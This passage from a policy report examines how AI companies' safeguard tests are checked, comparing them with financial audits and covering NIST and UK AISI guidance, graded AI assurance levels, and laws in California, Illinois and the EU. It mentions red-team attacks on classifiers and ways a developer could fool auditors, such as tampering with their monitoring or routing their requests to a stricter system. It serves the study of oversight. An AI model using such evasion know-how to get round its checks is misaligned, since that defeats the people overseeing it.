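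For these reasons, it is useful to ask whether officials in any government test checked the company's result or ran their own test. UK AISI ran its own test by attacking GPT-5.5, and found a weakness it might well have missed if it had only checked OpenAI's numbers.

The American government's nearest counterpart to UK AISI's principles is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, released the second draft in January 2025. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST called the practices voluntary and invited comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still listed the document as in consultation in December 2025. A company that says it follows this guidance should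 therefore specify which draft it means.

NIST has also drafted a general method for evaluating AI. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft, NIST AI 200-2, which was open for comments until 6 October 2026. Organisations can use its four stages to design their own evaluations of anything from simple statistical models to AI agents. ANSI's summary doesn't mention safeguards against misuse. The method could help a tester plan a safeguard test, but readers couldn't use it to judge whether six or 600 hours of testing were enough.

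NIST also published an outline of a standard on AI testing. It planned to turn the outline into a draft and submit it to a committee led by the private sector, which could propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. After that, NIST would have no more influence than any other participant. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, asked for a separate appendix on the most advanced general-purpose models, because their risks call for tests that narrower systems don't need.

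Britain, the United States, the European Union and seven other countries belong to a network of government evaluators that would be a natural place to agree on common rules for safeguard tests. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, published guidance for third-party evaluators. UK AISI called it the network's first guidance document and said that agreeing on such practices should make evaluations easier to compare. But the guidance does not cover safeguard testing or red-teaming, so it does not yet give the two governments that companies cite most often joint rules on how to attack a safeguard or what to publish afterwards.

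### The documents and the seven questions

The table compares the main documents with the seven questions. Repairs get the least attention.

| Document | Does it cover safeguard tests? | Which questions does it address? | Must the answers be public? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's principles and template | Yes | Configuration, findings, plans for retesting, and the use of outside testers | No. Publication is a suggestion. | Nobody, though UK AISI sees value in third-party review. |
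| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks | Yes, mostly as internal assessments | Each company's own process. Outside tests of safeguards are largely at its discretion. | Each company decides most of the detail. | Mainly the company itself, apart from any legal duties. |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | No, only chemical and biological capability tests | How the company tested capabilities, and the results | Yes, for a full score | Anyone can score a published card, but nobody enforces the standard. |
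| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Yes | Tester, configuration, access, findings, and who reports them | Yes, in its public reports, except for sensitive information | SecureBio names no outside checker. |
| OpenAI's playbook | Yes | Configuration, effort, method of attack and findings, but not dates or repairs | Recommended, subject to security and confidentiality | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum report on outside assessments | Yes | Why and how companies use outside assessors | No | Nobody |
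| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Yes, as part of managing misuse risk | General practices for developers | No. The practices are voluntary. | Nobody |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science guidance | No | None for safeguard tests | No | Nobody |

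## Laws and audits that could replace public evidence

Under most of the published methods, nobody outside the company checks whether its account of a safeguard test is accurate. Companies can't solve this by publishing everything, because some details have to stay secret. But outsiders can still learn from evidence they never see if someone they have reason to trust examines it and tells them what it supports. Investors, for example, don't see the invoices and bank records behind a company's accounts, so they rely on an auditor who has checked a sample of them and signed an opinion.

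### Why investors can rely on an audit

Five conditions make that opinion worth having:

- A public standard. Accounting rules define terms such as revenue and debt, so readers know what an auditor means by calling the accounts fair.
- Sufficient access. The auditor can ask for any relevant record. If managers refuse, the auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.
- Independence. Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, and their fee can't depend on the result.
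- A signed opinion with a stated scope. It names the accounts and the period, and says how much confidence the work supports. A full audit gives "reasonable" assurance, and a lighter review gives "limited" assurance.
- Penalties for false statements. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and auditors can lose the right to practise.

Access and independence both matter in an audit, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's safeguards are much weaker than it claims. An auditor with good access would find 80% of such problems and never raise a false alarm. If this auditor reports nothing wrong, the chance of a serious problem falls to about 5% (0.04/0.84). If the auditor fears losing the client and reports only half of the problems it finds, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 13% (0.12/0.92).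 A clean report from an honest auditor with too little access to find more than a quarter of the problems lowers it only to about 16%.

Financial audits still fail, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It also describes an "expectations gap", because many people believe an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less and have a weak record of detecting deliberate deception. After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

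### How government testing compares

UK AISI and CAISI do best on access. They have been given classifier scores, a monitor's reasoning and models that don't refuse requests. According to Brundage and colleagues, most private evaluators get only the access that any paying customer has. But companies grant this access voluntarily, and UK AISI could not require it when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. A financial auditor denied access in this way would have to report it. UK AISI could similarly publish a list of the models it requested but didn't receive.

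The two institutes are independent in one important respect, since the companies don't pay them. But they still need the companies' goodwill, and CAISI must also defend American technology against foreign regulation. The government itself can have a stake in a result, as the Commerce Department did after it let Claude Fable 5 return.

Government testing is further from an audit on the other three conditions. UK AISI has published principles, but each company chooses the requirement its safeguards must meet, and in 2025 OpenAI's own policies determined what counted as a failure. Signed opinions are also rare. UK AISI's 2026 posts on named models come closest, but they mostly concern capabilities. Before 2026, a company that misquoted a government tester mainly risked damage to its reputation, along with penalties under general consumer and securities law where those laws applied. Some American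 states have since passed laws on false statements about AI risk.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that every audit of an AI company should state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in how much the auditor checks directly rather than taking the company's word. The first two can catch mistakes and careless work. The higher two are meant to catch deliberate deception too, but Brundage and colleagues considered neither feasible at the time.

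| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks. Programming access to several versions, classifiers that can be switched on and off, and some private documents. | The tests found no glaring problem in this system. | Documents may not match practice. The auditor largely takes the company's word. |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. A partial view of the model's internal workings, unredacted safety cases, decision records, and staff interviews. | The company ran its tests as described, and the tested model is the one on sale. | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and long-running concealment. |
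| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and the right to examine any system or decision. | There are no major undisclosed training runs, and the safety evidence holds up on direct inspection. | Very sophisticated deception, for instance through tampering with the auditor's monitoring. |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Checks on the hardware itself, short-notice inspections, and several independent teams. | The company is keeping to its commitments even if it has been trying to cheat. | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet. |

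The 99% block rate that Anthropic reported for Fable 5's new classifier illustrates the differences. At AAL-1, an auditor could replay the technique from the Amazon report on a system that Anthropic supplied and publish the success rate. At AAL-2, the auditor could also reproduce Anthropic's own test and confirm that customers were getting the same classifier. An AAL-3 auditor would keep monitoring after the launch and could withdraw its opinion if Anthropic later loosened the classifier. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that Anthropic had secretly sent the auditor's requests to a stricter system.

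Government testers' access to models currently falls somewhere between the first two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2. UK AISI worked with OpenAI for months in 2025 and could examine separate layers of the safeguards, which goes beyond a typical AAL-1 audit. But an AAL-2 auditor must verify that the tested system is the deployed one, and UK AISI could not do this for GPT-5.5. The published accounts of government safeguard tests also do not describe interviews with staff from different departments or a review of how the company decided to release the model. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

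They want auditors to examine whole companies because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the company. One of their examples is "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the best-protected product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. Anthropic's contractor conversations fit this description because its biological weapons classifiers did not cover them for almost a year.

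Brundage and colleagues also propose that each opinion list the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and a safety configuration, and lapse when one of them changes materially. This suits safeguards, which companies adjust often. However, nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. If every new threshold counted, the opinion might expire within a week. If only a new model counted, the company could replace all its classifiers and keep the opinion.

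The authors estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several work for organisations that could sell such audits, including UL Solutions and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience and a professional interest in the idea.

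### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a transparency report with each new model. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved.

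"The extent" suggests more than a name, but a company could try to satisfy the requirement with a single sentence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company that reported that CAISI had tested its model for two weeks would have disclosed something about the extent of the involvement but nothing about the findings. The company would still have to summarise the results of its own risk assessments, so it couldn't leave out the subject entirely.

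The ban on false statements may be more useful. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban also covers statements outside the transparency report, so it should apply to a blog post about government testing. A company would probably violate the law if it announced that UK AISI had found its protections against bioweapons adequate when the institute had broken them in an hour. Anthropic's phrase "extraordinarily strong" is a much harder case, because CAISI's researchers may well have agreed with it, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

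The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. An investigation might worry a company more than the fine, since the state's attorney general could demand the test records that outsiders can't see.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they have to justify the redactions. Outsiders at least learn that something is missing, which METR could not guarantee for its report on four companies.

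An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that date would give an auditing industry time to grow. Legislators then removed the requirement, according to a later California Legislature analysis. A few months before the law passed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) had advised the state to "trust but verify", recommending clear standards for disclosure and ways to verify companies' safety claims independently. SB 53 requires disclosure, but it doesn't set clear standards for it or provide for independent verification.

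In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that proposals under discussion in New York and Illinois included annual third-party audits. New York's amended RAISE Act requires disclosure and incident reports, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in it of the audit that Illinois adopted. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

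Two other California bills focused on auditors. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state from 2027, and created a public register and a way for anyone to report misconduct. SB 813, in its 2025 version, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence if sued for harm. This would give companies a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about liability shields in general, and warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

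### The Illinois audit

On 7 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the bill's main addition to what the laws in California and New York require. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes close to meeting several of the conditions that make a financial audit reliable.

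From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the act's main section. That section requires the company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. Like California's law, the section also bans false statements, so the auditor should have to consider whether the company has misled people about its safeguards. An auditor who can read the government tester's report could then check what the company says about the testing.

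The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company may impose security rules, such as banning notes or requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. The act doesn't specifically mention access to the models. An auditor could argue that testing a classifier is reasonably necessary to decide whether a company has followed its own framework, but a company could reply that the audit concerns compliance and that documents are enough. If the companies win that argument, an Illinois audit could check decisions and records more thoroughly than any government test has, but include no jailbreak attempts.

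Under the independence rules, the auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the company chooses the auditor, and the section doesn't limit how many years the same firm can stay or how soon its staff can take a job with the company.

The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also explain the method, name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and be signed by the lead auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions". The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the act lets the company redact that version too.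 Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.

The weakest part is the standard, because the auditor compares the company with a framework that the company wrote itself. In its framework, for example, OpenAI promises outside safeguard tests only when it judges that a release warrants them. An auditor could establish whether OpenAI made that judgement and recorded its reasons, but couldn't fault the company for deciding against a test. Still, a company that makes a firm promise will have to keep it or have the deviation disclosed in a public report.

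The act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap. It covers expert help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons if that help could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It covers cyberattacks on the same scale only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". California's definition is almost identical. These laws therefore address claims about bioweapons safeguards, such as OpenAI's in September 2025, but may not address a claim that a chatbot won't help a human hacker, even though hacking was the main concern in the cases of 2026.

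Developers can also satisfy the act by following equivalent federal rules, if the state designates them and they require independent audits at least as strict as the act's. A separate, looser bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat certain agreements with a federal agency as compliance with one of the bill's duties, so a company's cooperation with a body such as CAISI might count legally in its favour whatever the testers found.

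### The European Union sends more to the regulator

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the main difference from California's law is that European disclosures go directly to regulators.

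Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories have to undergo independent external evaluations, including after release, unless they can't find qualified evaluators. The code also exempts models that are "similarly safe" to one the company has already assessed. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

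For each of the most capable models, a signatory sends a detailed report on risks and safeguards to the Commission's AI Office, together with any available reports from the external evaluators. The public gets a summary at most. European officials may therefore know much more about a safeguard test than European customers, who have to rely on the AI Office to act if something is wrong. The AI Office doesn't publish a signed opinion on each model, so its silence could mean that it is satisfied or that it hasn't finished its review.

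| Law | What reaches the public | What reaches only the regulator | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, risk assessment results, and the extent of third-party involvement, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar disclosures | Incident reports | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar disclosures, plus a summary and redacted copy of the annual audit | Incident reports within 72 hours, and summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
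| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, where the code calls for them | Full model reports, with external evaluators' reports | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic left UK AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 in the same month that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. He made the proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

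An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, so it could see safeguards change from week to week and learn about decisions as the company makes them. Brundage and colleagues reserve such access for AAL-3. This access would address the main weakness of pre-release tests, which is that the tested system can differ from the product. But someone who shares an office with the people under review may come to sympathise with them, and financial auditors have rules against this kind of familiarity. The value to outsiders also depends on what the evaluator is allowed to publish.

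On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

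In corporate finance, an external auditor reports to a committee of the board, but it also publishes an opinion for shareholders based on public rules, and a regulator inspects its work. If an AI company can choose both the auditor and the standard, and the auditor reports only to the board, outsiders will learn little more than that an audit took place. An accord that nobody can enforce has no penalties of its own, but a company that lied about keeping to it could still violate SB 53 if the lie concerned catastrophic risk.

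Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, so he knows how a stronger system of audits works. His appointment leaves open who will audit the companies, what standard the auditors will apply and whether the public will see their opinions.

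### Objections to relying on auditors

A private auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. Illinois's ban on tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result only partly solves this, because the auditor can still fear losing next year's contract over a bad report. The problem is worse in AI because there are so few clients. Rules for financial auditors typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm whose only work was auditing all six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

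Brundage and colleagues accept the objection and list other sources of money, such as insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. They consider insurers promising, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But they found little evidence on how well these funding models work, so they recommended research rather than a particular model. Smaller measures can help in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings, which Illinois requires.

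A second worry is that the methods aren't ready. Auditors have no agreed criteria for how strong a safeguard should be, and a bad audit could give people false confidence. There may also be too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations that specialise in evaluating frontier AI, including government institutes, probably employ only a few hundred people full-time. Because of these concerns, California's legislators postponed their audit requirement to 2030, and they later dropped it.

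Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can start with modest claims and label them honestly. In an AAL-1 opinion, auditors can report that they attacked one version for three weeks and got through twice, without a theory of how safe is safe enough. Readers still have to notice the label, and the expectations gap in finance suggests that many won't. Once "independently audited" appears in an advertisement, the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-3 could be lost as easily as the difference between a capability test and a safeguard test has been.

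Companies worry most about security. An auditor with deep access could leak a model's weights or a collection of working jailbreaks, and attackers have already stolen a key from METR. Companies considering a merger handle a similar risk by letting a small, isolated team examine sensitive files in a controlled room. One technical option is PySyft, which Anthropic and UK AISI have tried. It uses protected areas of a processor to hide the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the company. So far they have used it only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

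Strict security can weaken an audit, however. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat the main steps, whereas Illinois lets companies ban note-taking. An auditor working from memory can still sign an opinion, but an inspector would later have little to check it against. One solution would be to let auditors take full notes and leave them locked up on the company's premises, where a state inspector could read them. The act allows this but doesn't require it.
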